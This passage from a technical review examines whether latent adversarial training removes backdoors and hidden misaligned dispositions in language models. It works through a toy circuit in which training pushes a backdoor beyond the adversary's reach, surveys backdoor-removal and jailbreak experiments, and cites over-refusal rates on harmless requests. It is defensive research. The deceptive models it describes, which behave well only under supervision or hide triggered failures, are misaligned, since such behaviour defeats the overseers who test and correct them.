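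Continuity also fails if the activation that triggers the failure is hard to reach. Suppose one activation is very large when the model has seen the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes per activation can't move it far enough directly. The Surgeon would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into this one, and finding the right combination could be as hard as factoring the number. The reader who raised this problem proposed limiting the total change across activations, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Jermyn liked the idea and also wanted limits derived from the Agent's weights, since the weights determine how large activations can normally become.

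Later methods adopted something close to a budget shared across activations. With a Euclidean budget of 10, an adversary can move one activation by 10 or a hundred activations by 1 each. This addresses the objection to capping each activation separately, but the adversary still cannot flip a switch that needs a change of 50.

A commenter using the name Jozdien asked why such training would not push the Agent to scramble its internals, since a network whose latents are hard to manipulate is also safe from the Surgeon. Casper, replying under Jermyn's post, thought this unlikely in general, because a model could scramble its activations on purpose only if it knew them and could control them, which would be very difficult. But Jozdien's worry doesn't depend on a scheming Agent, because gradient descent favors any change to the weights that lowers the loss under attack, including one that puts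 a bad circuit just beyond the Surgeon's reach. When Jozdien put it that way, Jermyn agreed that it could happen, but hoped that genuine robustness would be easier for training to find.

Jermyn added that one can always make the Surgeon more powerful, but should stop short of the point where no Agent could behave well. The method therefore depends on whether any Surgeon is strong enough to find the bad circuit and weak enough for a good Agent to beat. Jozdien doubted that a Surgeon small enough for people to understand could be made arbitrarily strong. Zeyu Qin, another commenter, rejected the premise, arguing that altering an inner state selectively is no easier than searching for a bad input. Gradients do make it easy to find *some* harmful change to the latents, which is an advantage over searching through text. But finding the change that corresponds to the feared behaviour is a separate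 problem, and Qin's doubt is reasonable there.

### Robustness to disturbance and the model's goals

Barnett and Gillen (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a broader objection in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*. They argued that training on behaviour does not fully determine the goals of AI systems able to carry out scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If developers train a system to make money legally and punish it for stealing, it might learn the goal they intended, or it might learn to make money, plus a separate filter that rejects actions resembling theft. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well. On a later task, the system with the filter might hire someone else to steal.

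In the discussion that followed, Jeremy Gillen said that latent adversarial training could make a system robust to a few more kinds of internal disturbance but would not help with any problem the report had been about. The money-making example illustrates a possible reason for this view. If an adversary disabled the filter, the system would propose theft and the loss would rise. Training would correct this, but it could do so by strengthening the filter or by changing the goal, and the loss would be the same either way. A stronger filter is useful, but less so than the change of goal the developers wanted.

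Another participant answered that partial improvements might be enough to matter, because a deceptive system behaves well whenever it believes it is under supervision, and adversarial training might make it believe this in more situations. Gillen granted that this would be a good position to be in, if developers could tell that they had such a system and that their changes were helping. Gillen also said it would count as evidence to show that manipulating activations during training fixes some non-trivial misbehaviour outside the training distribution, preferably in a system that plans towards outcomes.

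### Where a small disturbance presses

Mathematics gives a more exact account of what the untargeted adversary does, at least when its budget is small. Write $h$ for the latents of one example. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \delta\cdot\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h)$$

The last term is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient and uses its full length, so

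$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(h+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h)\|$$

Training on the disturbed example therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on how steep the loss is around the undisturbed latents. This flattens the loss around examples of good behaviour, most strongly where it is steepest.

In the earlier two-number example, the margin was 2.0 and the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.88. The steepness is the probability of the wrong answer times the length of $w$, or 0.12 × 5 ≈ 0.60. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.0179, and the true rise is 0.0191. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the budget used earlier, it predicts 0.18 and the true rise is 0.35, so the approximation is poor at that size, though it still gives the right direction.

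The formula also explains why random changes are weak. A random $\delta$ is as likely to point down the slope as up it, so its average effect is zero to first order. The remaining average effect comes from the curvature of the loss.

The loss becomes less steep as the model grows more confident. If the margin is 10 instead of 2, the probability of the wrong answer is about 0.00005, and a change of length 0.3 raises the loss by less than 0.0002. Sleeper agents behave well on ordinary prompts with high confidence, so a small latent change gives training almost nothing to correct. Developers need a large budget to create a useful error, but the first-order approximation then no longer describes everything the adversary could do.

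### A hidden circuit that the adversary misses

The same example can be extended to include a harmful circuit. This is an invented network, small enough to check every step. Let a third latent, $z$, track whether some trigger is present. Its value is 0.2 on ordinary inputs, and the circuit does nothing until $z$ exceeds 1:

$$\text{margin} = 3\ell_1 + 4\ell_2 - 10\max(0,\, z-1)$$

On ordinary inputs the margin is still 2.0, so ordinary tests don't reveal the circuit. If a real trigger raises $z$ to 5, the circuit subtracts 40 from the margin and the model gives the wrong answer.

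An adversary with a budget of 1 can move the ordinary latents against $w$, which cuts the margin by 5, or raise $z$ to 1.2, which cuts it by 2. Combining the two attacks cuts the margin by at most 3.2 once the circuit is active. A perfect adversary, one that always finds the best attack, therefore does not activate the circuit, so training puts no pressure on it.

The picture changes with a larger budget, as the table shows.

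| Budget ε | Cut in margin from the ordinary direction | Largest cut that uses the circuit | Cut found by gradient ascent from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Out of reach | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 25.5 | 15 |

The two kinds of attack are equally effective at a budget of about 1.3. At that budget, the ordinary attack alone cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.88 to about 0.01, so the model fails the task under attack well before the circuit becomes worth using. These figures quantify the trade-off Jermyn and Jozdien discussed.

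At a budget of 3, the best attack does use the circuit. It moves the ordinary latents by about 1.3 and $z$ by about 2.7, and cuts the margin by 25.5. But gradient ascent starting from zero never finds this attack. Below the threshold, a slight increase in $z$ changes nothing, so the gradient in that direction is exactly zero. Every round moves along the ordinary direction, and the search stops after cutting the margin by 15.

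Starting from a random $\delta$, as He and colleagues do, helps in this tiny network because a random change of length 3 has a better than one in three chance of raising $z$ past the threshold. It would not help in a network with 4,096 latents per word fragment, where a random change of that length typically moves $z$ by about 0.05, and $z$ must move by 0.8 to cross the threshold.

Real networks mostly use smooth functions without such sharp corners, which gives the adversary a gradient to follow. If the circuit's corner becomes a gentle bend, $2\ln(1+e^{5(z-1)})$, the gradient for $z$ is 0.18 at the start, against 5 for the ordinary direction. After eight rounds with a budget of 3 and steps of 0.6, $z$ has risen from 0.2 to about 0.38. A search a few times longer would reach the circuit. So a short search can miss a hidden circuit even when there is a gradient toward it, and a longer search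 needs more computation when searching already takes most of the procedure's computation.

Even if the adversary finds the circuit, training may not remove it. In the sharp-corner example, suppose a perfect adversary with a budget of 3 attacks through the circuit. Training can lower the circuit's strength, which is 10, or raise its threshold, which is 1, and a small change to the threshold restores more of the margin than an equal change to the strength. With a learning rate of 0.1, two updates raise the threshold to about 3.0 but lower the strength only to 9.7. The circuit now activates so far from the ordinary latents that the adversary goes back to attacking the ordinary direction, and training stops changing the circuit. A real trigger that raises $z$ to 5 would still subtract about 20 from the margin.

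Training has moved the flaw out of the adversary's range, as Jozdien feared, although no part of this small network schemes or knows that it is under attack. Training has also helped somewhat, because a weaker trigger that raises $z$ to 2.5 no longer ruins the answer. Which effect matters more depends on how far real triggers push the latents compared with the budget, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that.

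### What the good examples leave unsaid

A broad misaligned disposition differs from this hidden circuit in one respect that favours the method. It shows itself across many unrelated situations, so the part of the network that produces it may already be partly active on ordinary inputs, where gradients can find it. Suppose the disposition corresponds to some direction $u$ in the latents, like the persona directions that researchers have extracted from language models. To first order, moving a distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ raises the loss by

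$$\varepsilon\; u\cdot\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h)$$

The adversary moves the latents along the gradient, so how far it moves them along $u$ depends on how closely the gradient aligns with $u$. If the gradient on some example has length 2 and its component along $u$ is 0.1, the adversary moves the latents only $0.05\varepsilon$ towards the disposition. If the component is 1.6, it moves them $0.8\varepsilon$.

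How far the adversary's perturbation moves the model towards an unlisted failure depends on the training example. Suppose a model tends to conceal its mistakes. If the desired-behaviour data includes a question about the capital of France, moving the model towards concealment barely changes the probability of "Paris", so the adversary gains almost nothing from that move. If the data includes a coding assistant that has just deleted a file by accident, and the desired answer admits it, the same move makes the desired answer much less likely. Training then has an error related to concealment to correct, although no one wrote a concealing answer or used the word.

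Training therefore counteracts a disposition only if a shift towards it raises the loss on the desired-behaviour data. Developers partly specify the failures they want to prevent when they choose that data. They do not have to describe bad answers, but they must include situations in which a model with the bad disposition would answer differently from one with the good disposition. Sheshadri and colleagues specified the failure almost completely in their untargeted comparison, where the only desired behaviour was refusing harmful requests. A large and varied collection of good conduct specifies much less, so training on it may counteract a wider range of failures.

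Untargeted latent adversarial training has an advantage over listing failures, because it is easier to write good answers for a few thousand varied situations than to foresee how a model might go wrong in them. A disposition that affects many situations is likely to affect some of those. The advantage is weaker for a disposition that shows only when the stakes are high or supervision is absent, since a model with that disposition gives the same answers as a good model everywhere else.

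Even a perfect adversary would not remove this dependence on data. Barnett and Gillen accept that adversarial training with a perfect training signal would, in the limit, produce good behaviour on every input. But they object that providing this signal would require people to supply all the answers in advance, and people want advanced AI for problems whose answers they don't have. The objection is weaker for an ordinary chat model, because people know what a good reply looks like in most situations. It applies more to the scientific systems Barnett and Gillen had in mind, where an overseer may be unable to tell a good research proposal from sabotage.

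### What a proof has established

Theorists have proved results about continuous adversarial training, a simpler version of the method in which the adversary alters the embeddings instead of the hidden layers. Researchers had found that it protects language models against jailbreak prompts made of actual words, although training never uses such prompts, and the reason was unclear. A 2026 analysis offers an explanation based on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

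The task in the analysis is linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, such as "the output is twice the first number plus the second", and a new input whose output the model must predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the pairs each time. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified network that leaves the usual nonlinear function out of its attention step. This simplification lets mathematicians analyse it exactly.

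The analysis proves an upper bound on the error under attack for models trained with adversarial changes to the embeddings. The bound falls as training uses a larger perturbation radius, which plays the role of $\varepsilon$. Training against larger perturbations in the continuous space therefore gives a better guarantee against attacks through the prompt.

The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, the table of weights that turns inputs into vectors. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. As a simplified example, a matrix might turn an input change of size 1 into an embedding change of size 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A training radius of 1 would cover only the second. The same work adds a term based on these singular values to the training objective, and reports a better balance between jailbreak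 resistance and usefulness in real language models.

This proof supports one step in the case for latent training, that robustness to continuous disturbances can carry over to discrete attacks that training never included. But its assumptions leave out most of what makes unlisted failures hard to reach. The disturbance enters at the embeddings, so the proof doesn't cover changes to hidden layers. The network is linear where a hidden circuit would need a threshold. And each regression problem has a single correct number, so every possible failure raises the loss, whereas a model with a bad disposition can give the desired answer on every training example.

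## Tests on unseen attacks and implanted backdoors

Theory does not settle how much good examples can help against flaws that do not appear in them. Casper and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question, posting their study in March 2024 and publishing a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The study covers three tasks: labelling photographs, detecting descriptions of injury in text, and writing replies as a chatbot. In each task, the researchers planted flaws in a model, trained it further on clean data, and measured how much of each flaw was left.

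### The shared design

In every experiment, the researchers first fine-tune a model on poisoned data, which includes examples designed to teach it backdoors. They then fine-tune it on clean data using latent adversarial training, adversarial training on the input (the pixels of a photograph or the embeddings of a text), or random latent changes as a control.

The second stage of training uses neither the backdoors' triggers nor their outputs. It therefore uses less information than a developer would have if they knew what a backdoor makes the model do but not its trigger.

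Measuring robustness alone would be misleading, because destroying a model can also bring a backdoor's success rate down to zero. The forum post *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* makes this point, and therefore counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stays about as useful on three tests of general ability. Casper and colleagues address this by plotting ordinary performance against robustness. Each point is a checkpoint, a model saved at one moment in a training run with one perturbation budget.

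Suppose checkpoint A loses no ordinary accuracy and gains 2 points of robustness, B loses 1 and gains 5, C loses 2 and gains 4, and D loses 4 and gains 8. B is better than C on both measures, which rules out C. The choice among A, B and D depends on how much accuracy a developer will give up. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which any alternative that is better on one measure is worse on the other. One method Pareto-dominates another if its frontier has higher robustness at every level of accuracy loss.

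Casper and colleagues use the area under the frontier to reduce the comparison to one number, and report how much more latent training improved that area than adversarial training did. The percentages are ratios between two gains, so they don't show how many more photographs a model gets right. For example, a 68% greater improvement could mean that adversarial training enlarged the area by 0.050 and latent training by 0.084, or that the gains were only 0.0050 and 0.0084.

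| Task and model | Test | Which method gave the best trade-offs | Extra gain in area over adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 18 unseen types of attack | Latent training | 68% |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 4 patch backdoors | Latent training | 68% |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 4 natural-feature backdoors | Latent training | 1.5% |
| Injury detection, DeBERTa-v3-large | Attacks written by people | Latent training in the middle of the frontier | 1.1% |
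| Injury detection, DeBERTa-v3-large | 8 mislabelled sentences | Latent training in the middle of the frontier | 1.0% |
| Chat, Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | Replies that people rejected | No clear difference | No figure |
| Chat, Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | 8 keyword backdoors | Latent training | No figure |
| Chat, Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | Harmful replies | Latent training | No figure |
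| Chat, Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | 8 keyword backdoors | Adversarial training | No figure |

A frontier shows a method's best results across all its runs, selected after testing. A developer facing an unknown flaw has to choose one run without seeing those results. Latent training also has an extra setting, the layer, and for the injury detector Casper and colleagues compared layers on the same human-written attacks that they used in the main test. The people choosing the settings had therefore already seen the attacks, though the model had not. Adversarial training on embeddings had no layer to choose, so the comparison may be biased towards latent training. This possible bias matters most where the gains are small.

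### Photographs

The researchers trained and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. Four of its backdoors used a 64-by-64-pixel patch placed on the photograph as the trigger. The other four used a natural feature that already appears in some photographs. Each trigger made the model give a randomly chosen wrong label. The second stage was a single pass through the clean training photographs.

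The unseen attacks came from a collection of 20 types that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019. Casper and colleagues left out two that make the same kind of small pixel changes used in their adversarial training, and kept the other 18, which alter photographs in other ways.

Every checkpoint on every frontier came from latent adversarial training, rather than from training with random changes to the hidden layer or adversarial changes to the pixels. The gain therefore comes from the adversary's search and not merely from noise in the hidden layer.

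In most runs of adversarial training on pixels, most checkpoints were less robust to the 18 unseen attacks than the model had been before training. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that this kind of training could improve robustness to their attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own runs also improved it. A developer who tested only against small pixel changes would have missed this loss of robustness, because it affected failures that no one had specified.

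The image task suits latent training in two ways, which matter when interpreting the 68% gains. First, the attacked layer is near the end of ResNet-50. After it, the network only averages the latents across the image and applies one weight matrix to score each label. The adversary can therefore push the latents almost directly towards any wrong label, including the one a backdoor would produce, and there are no later layers where a hidden circuit could sit. Second, every failure in this task is a wrong label on a photograph whose correct label is known, so every failure raises the loss.

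The tests also don't show whether the backdoor is gone. The part of the network that recognises the patch comes before the attacked layer, and the adversary only imitates the effect of that recognition. Training may weaken the recognition, or it may widen the gap between the right label's score and the others, so that the patch no longer shifts the scores enough to change the answer. Accuracy on patched photographs would rise in either case.

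The gain on natural-feature backdoors was tiny, and Casper and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that ordinary photographs already contain the trigger. If the trigger were a fork, for example, the clean training set would include correctly labeled photographs of forks, so any training on that set would correct the backdoor directly and leave little for latent training to add. Patches never appear in clean photographs, so patch backdoors better imitate a flaw that the training data doesn't cover. If this explanation holds, the larger gain, on patch backdoors, is the more relevant one.

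### Descriptions of injury

The second task used DeBERTa-v3-large as the injury detector, with a dataset that Ziegler and colleagues built to study how reliable a classifier can be made when people's safety depends on it. Casper and colleagues counted examples marked "unsure" as injurious and balanced the two classes.

The eight backdoors were complete sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Four described people being hurt, such as one in which a robot violently attacks someone, but were labelled harmless. The other four described harmless events, such as a robot doctor healing a patient, but were labelled injurious. The model therefore memorised eight mistakes. The experiment did not test whether a new sentence that shares a phrase with one of the eight would set off the same mistake, which is how a backdoor with a real trigger would work.

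None of the three methods trained on adversarial text. The unseen attacks were sentences people had written to fool similar classifiers, so success on them would show that training with continuous perturbations inside the network can protect against text attacks.

The study scores these tests by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen injurious text as more injurious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For the backdoors, four sentences of each kind give only 16 pairs, so the score moves in steps of about 0.06.

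Latent training did not dominate these frontiers as it had with photographs, and some of the best trade-offs came from the other two methods. It led in what Casper and colleagues call the "elbow", the middle stretch of the frontier where a model gains robustness without giving up much ordinary performance. A developer would probably want a model from that stretch. But latent training's gains in area exceeded those of adversarial training by only about 1%, and the study gives no margin of error for them. Differences of that size could come from chance or from choosing layer 3 using the same attacks. The result supports only the claim that latent training did as well as adversarial training, and perhaps slightly better.

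### Why the gains differ so much

The type of network may explain part of the gap between photographs and text. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, by Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, reports that adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust but worse on new ordinary images. Encoders such as DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once, gain little robustness, with little loss in other performance. Decoders such as Llama, which write text one piece at a time, gain robustness when the adversary works across several layers.

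Altinisik and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that real data fill only a thin region, called a manifold, of the space of possible inputs. Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static, for instance, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. According to their explanation, adversarial examples outside the manifold make a model more robust, while those inside it help the model do well on new ordinary data.

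The results for photographs and injury detection fit this pattern, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The image adversary acted near the end of its network and the text adversary near the beginning. Programs generated the image attacks, while people wrote the text attacks, and the planted flaws differed too. If the pattern does hold, the image experiments, including their 68% gains, are a poor basis for estimating what latent training might do to a chatbot. Casper and colleagues also disturbed only one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, whereas Altinisik and colleagues describe robustness in decoders that came from disturbing several.

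### Harmful text without a trigger

In the third task, Casper and colleagues first made Llama-2-7B-chat worse by training it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, a mixture chosen to imitate pretraining on web data. They did this once with Anthropic-HH, which consists of pairs of chatbot replies in which one was preferred and the other rejected, and once with BeaverTails, which consists of prompts with replies labeled "harmless" or "harmful". The second stage of training used only desirable examples.

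The test on undesirable text is the study's closest proxy for a broad misaligned disposition, because harmful replies have no trigger or fixed wording and the second stage contains none of them. On BeaverTails, latent training Pareto-dominated adversarial training. For a given loss on harmless replies, it left the model with a higher loss on harmful ones, which is better because the model then assigns them lower probability.

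On Anthropic-HH, all the results lay close to a single line, so a checkpoint's loss on the preferred replies largely determined its loss on the rejected ones, whichever method had produced it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the two sets of replies were very similar. This matters for the argument that training can counteract a disposition only where good and bad conduct differ in the data. A rejected reply is often just a slightly less helpful version of the preferred one, and a model can hardly learn to favour one over the other when its loss on both is almost the same.

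The BeaverTails result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a hidden disposition. This is partly because the study measured the loss on harmful replies and did not sample replies from the trained models to count how many were harmful. The loss scores each word given all the words before it. Only the scores for the first few words are much evidence of whether the model would begin a harmful reply, and the rest mostly reflect how well it continues one that has already begun.

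The harmful tendency was also overt. Ten thousand examples had taught the model to give harmful replies to ordinary prompts, so it readily behaved harmfully when the second stage began. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high would present a different problem. Finally, the harmless examples covered much the same topics as the harmful ones, and they came from a collection whose labellers had already decided what counts as harm. The training procedure did not require harmful answers, but the people who built its data had looked at thousands of them. A developer who doesn't know what form a flaw takes would have to assemble good examples without that help.

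### Keyword backdoors and a reversed result

Both chat experiments used the same eight backdoors. Each trigger was a word from the radio alphabet, such as "charlie" or "foxtrot", and each response was a fixed nonsense sentence. Casper and colleagues planted each backdoor by altering 25 desirable examples, so 200 of the 20,000 examples (1%) were poisoned.

Latent training dominated on Anthropic-HH, and adversarial training on the embeddings dominated on BeaverTails. The BeaverTails experiment was the only one in the study that adversarial training broadly won. The study does not explain the reversal. The triggers cannot account for it, because they were the same in both experiments, although a backdoor that depends on a single word should be easy to find for an adversary that can shift one word's embedding towards another's.

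Replacing one chat dataset with another changed which method worked better, even though the planted backdoors stayed the same. This reversal matters for anyone who hopes to tune the method on known flaws and use the same settings against an unknown one. The researchers did not tune the procedure on some backdoors and then measure it on others, which would be the most direct test of whether the settings carry over.

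Loss is an imperfect measure for backdoors as well, because a large relative change in loss can go with either a small or a large change in what the model writes. Suppose a model gives each word of a 15-word planted sentence a probability of 0.99, and training lowers that to 0.9. The average loss rises about tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.105. A model that always picks the most likely word would still recite the whole sentence. If it instead samples words according to their probabilities, the chance of a full recital falls from 86% to about 21%.

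Counting how often a model recites the planted sentence can miss a backdoor that survives in other words. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* criticises tests that look only for one exact output, because they treat a backdoor as cured when the model writes "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", even though the planted refusal remains. This matters less for a nonsense sentence about a grapefruit, which has no natural paraphrase, but it would matter a great deal for harmful behaviour, which can be expressed in many ways.

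### When training strengthens the backdoor

In some runs of the chat experiments, the model ended with a lower loss on the planted sentences than it had at the start of the second stage, so training on clean data had strengthened the backdoor. Casper and colleagues found this with all three methods, for certain settings and stopping points, and they compare it with a case in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor in the sleeper agents.

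The control, training under random changes, could also entrench a backdoor, so the effect doesn't require an adversary. This training should be close to ordinary fine-tuning, so continued training on clean data may be enough. The way the researchers planted the backdoors may also have contributed. They had altered *desirable* examples, and the second stage then trained the model to be better at desirable examples. Some of that improvement might have carried over to the sentences it had learned alongside them. The study does not test this explanation.

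Casper and colleagues attribute entrenchment to poorly configured training. This fits their plots, which track the loss on the planted sentences and so show which runs went wrong and when. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that loss. Two runs with equally good scores on ordinary data might have moved a hidden backdoor in opposite directions, and the developer couldn't tell them apart. Stopping slightly earlier or later could also change the outcome. The risk is therefore hardest to manage when the trigger is unknown, which is the case researchers propose the method for.

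It is less clear whether a broad disposition could become entrenched in the same way. The study reports entrenchment for the keyword backdoors, which ordinary prompts don't activate, but not for harmful text, which the clean data addresses more directly. This may be because entrenchment mainly affects flaws that the clean data doesn't address, but two chat experiments on one model are too few to establish that.

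### Newer and larger models

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test jailbreaks and that their largest model was Llama-2-7B-chat. They found latent training less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure, since results depend heavily on the choice of layer. They also warn that robustness to latent attacks could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend using several safeguards in and around a model when safety is critical.

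No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments on a newer or larger model, although the study came out almost three years ago. A study by He and colleagues uses the untargeted objective on models as recent as Llama-3.1-8B, but its aim is to make training more efficient, and it tests text attacks rather than planted backdoors. Chen and colleagues compare their method with four other latent methods on models of seven or eight billion parameters, but they do not include the original untargeted procedure.

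The closest thing to an outside test comes from *AdvBDGen*, in which Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues built backdoor triggers with no fixed wording. One language model learns to paraphrase each prompt so that a strong detector model can recognise the paraphrase and a weak one can't. They tried the attack on models up to Llama 3 8B, and poisoning as little as 3% of the fine-tuning data was enough to install an effective backdoor. These backdoors resisted most defences better than backdoors triggered by a constant phrase, but they did no better against defences based on latent adversarial training, a group in which Pathmanathan and colleagues include the method of Casper and colleagues.

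Equal performance on both kinds of backdoor fits the hypothesis behind the method, since elaborate wording should give an attacker no advantage against a defence that works on latents. However, performance would also be equal if both kinds mostly survived the defence.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They observed that latents change erratically from one layer to the next when a trigger activates a backdoor, but change smoothly in a clean model. Their defence adversarially perturbs the model during fine-tuning and trains it to keep these transitions smooth, using a small set of clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger. It substantially reduced the success of backdoor attacks at both model sizes. The perturbation serves a different objective from that of Casper and colleagues, so this is not a replication, but it is further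 evidence that training on clean data while perturbing a model internally can weaken a backdoor no one has located.

There is even less evidence from larger models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* includes experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times the size of the largest model in the original study, but they use only ordinary fine-tuning on everyday prompts, without perturbing the latents. The results surprised and confused the researchers. They can't yet say reliably what clean fine-tuning does to a backdoor in a model that large, and any test of latent training would need that as its baseline.

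## Jailbreak benchmarks with a target, without one, and with general traits

Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or compare their adversary with a targeted one. Sheshadri and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, tested a targeted adversary against jailbreaks and, for one model, also tested an untargeted version. That small comparison, in an appendix, is the only direct evidence on how much the target matters.

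### One model under both adversaries

The model was Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every trained version went through refusal training, which pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful reply, and makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. One version had only this training. The other two added an adversary that disturbed the embeddings and several hidden layers, which took about nine times as much computation.

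Sheshadri and colleagues then attacked each version in six ways. A direct request is an undisguised harmful question. In PAIR, a second language model rewords the question. AutoPrompt and GCG are automated searches for text that makes a model comply. Prefilling supplies the start of the model's reply, and many-shot jailbreaking uses very long prompts, here combined with GCG. StrongReject, an automatic grader built on GPT-4o, judged which attacks had worked. To measure any loss of general ability from the training, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions.

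| Test | Untrained | Refusal training alone | With untargeted adversary | With targeted adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (lower is safer) | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.375 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU (higher is better) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
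| MT-Bench (higher is better) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The untargeted adversary helped against PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, but it left the model more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG than refusal training alone did. Prefilling worked almost three times as often, a gap far larger than the variation between the three training runs. The targeted adversary matched or outperformed the other versions on every attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the untargeted adversary.

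These rates depend heavily on the grader. After reading replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks StrongReject counted as successful had failed. A second grader, from the benchmark HarmBench, counted many more attacks as successful. It put PAIR's success rate against the refusal-trained model at 60%, compared with 14% under StrongReject. The methods ranked in roughly the same order under both graders, but the untargeted version was scored only with StrongReject.

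### Why a target might help

Let $c$ be the refusal and $r$ the harmful reply, with both probabilities measured while the disturbance is in place. The targeted adversary tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\ln P(r) - \ln\big(1-P(c)\big)$$

The first term rewards the adversary for making the harmful reply likely, and the second rewards it for making the refusal unlikely. Sheshadri and colleagues give no formula for the untargeted adversary, but keeping only the second term matches their description of it.

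Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disturbance lowers the probability of the refusal from 0.9 to 0.05. The second term falls from 2.30 to 0.05, which leaves the untargeted adversary almost nothing to gain, whatever the model writes in place of the refusal. The targeted adversary can still gain much more by raising the probability of the harmful reply. If it raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the first term falls from 6.9 to 0.7.

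This affects what the model learns, because the training loss is the mirror image of the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\ln P(c) - \ln\big(1-P(r)\big)$$

When the harmful reply has a probability of 0.001, the last term is also about 0.001, so training barely pushes against that reply. When the adversary has raised the probability to 0.5, the term is 0.69. A targeted adversary therefore gives training something harmful to suppress, while an untargeted one mostly trains the model to recover its refusal. That may be why the two differ so much under prefilling, which interferes with the opening words where a refusal would normally come. It doesn't explain why the untargeted version also did worse than plain refusal training, which has no adversary to produce harmful text either. Sheshadri and colleagues offer no explanation.

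The untargeted adversary also worked only on harmful requests that the model should refuse, so the researchers had in effect supplied the category of harm. They mention no separate training loss for this version, so it probably also used the second half of the loss above, which needs written harmful replies. The untargeted method therefore had more help than it would have had against unlisted failures, and it still came second.

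It is also unclear how much perturbing the hidden layers helped. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a version in which the targeted adversary perturbed only the embeddings. It did nearly as well as the version that also perturbed hidden layers. Prefilling succeeded 4.3% of the time against the embeddings-only version and 2.9% against the other, and PAIR succeeded 3.0% and 2.5% of the time. Both differences are within the variation between runs. With the HarmBench grader, the gap for PAIR was larger, at 17.7% and 5.0%. They report no embeddings-only version of Llama 3, so their results for that model can't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings.

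### A search for variety

Training without a harmful target does not necessarily weaken the defence. Chen and colleagues built an adversary that adds a set of learned directions to the latents at a shallow layer while the model processes harmful requests. The directions are trained to cause large changes in the latents at a deeper layer, and each direction's changes should be similar across requests but different from those of the other directions. The adversary's objective includes neither producing harmful text nor raising the loss on the refusal.

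The score for a set of directions is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix whose columns are the average changes caused by each direction. If two directions each cause a change of length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ when the changes point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The adversary therefore gains more from a second kind of change than from repeating the first.

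Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions, and to keep the original model's predictions on harmless requests even while a direction is in place. The method of Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, switches the adversary off for harmless requests.

The table gives each model's average harmfulness score over seven kinds of jailbreak, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests from the OR-Bench benchmark that it refused. Lower is better for both.

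| Model | Harmfulness: untrained | Targeted | Target-free | Harmless requests refused: untrained | Targeted | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

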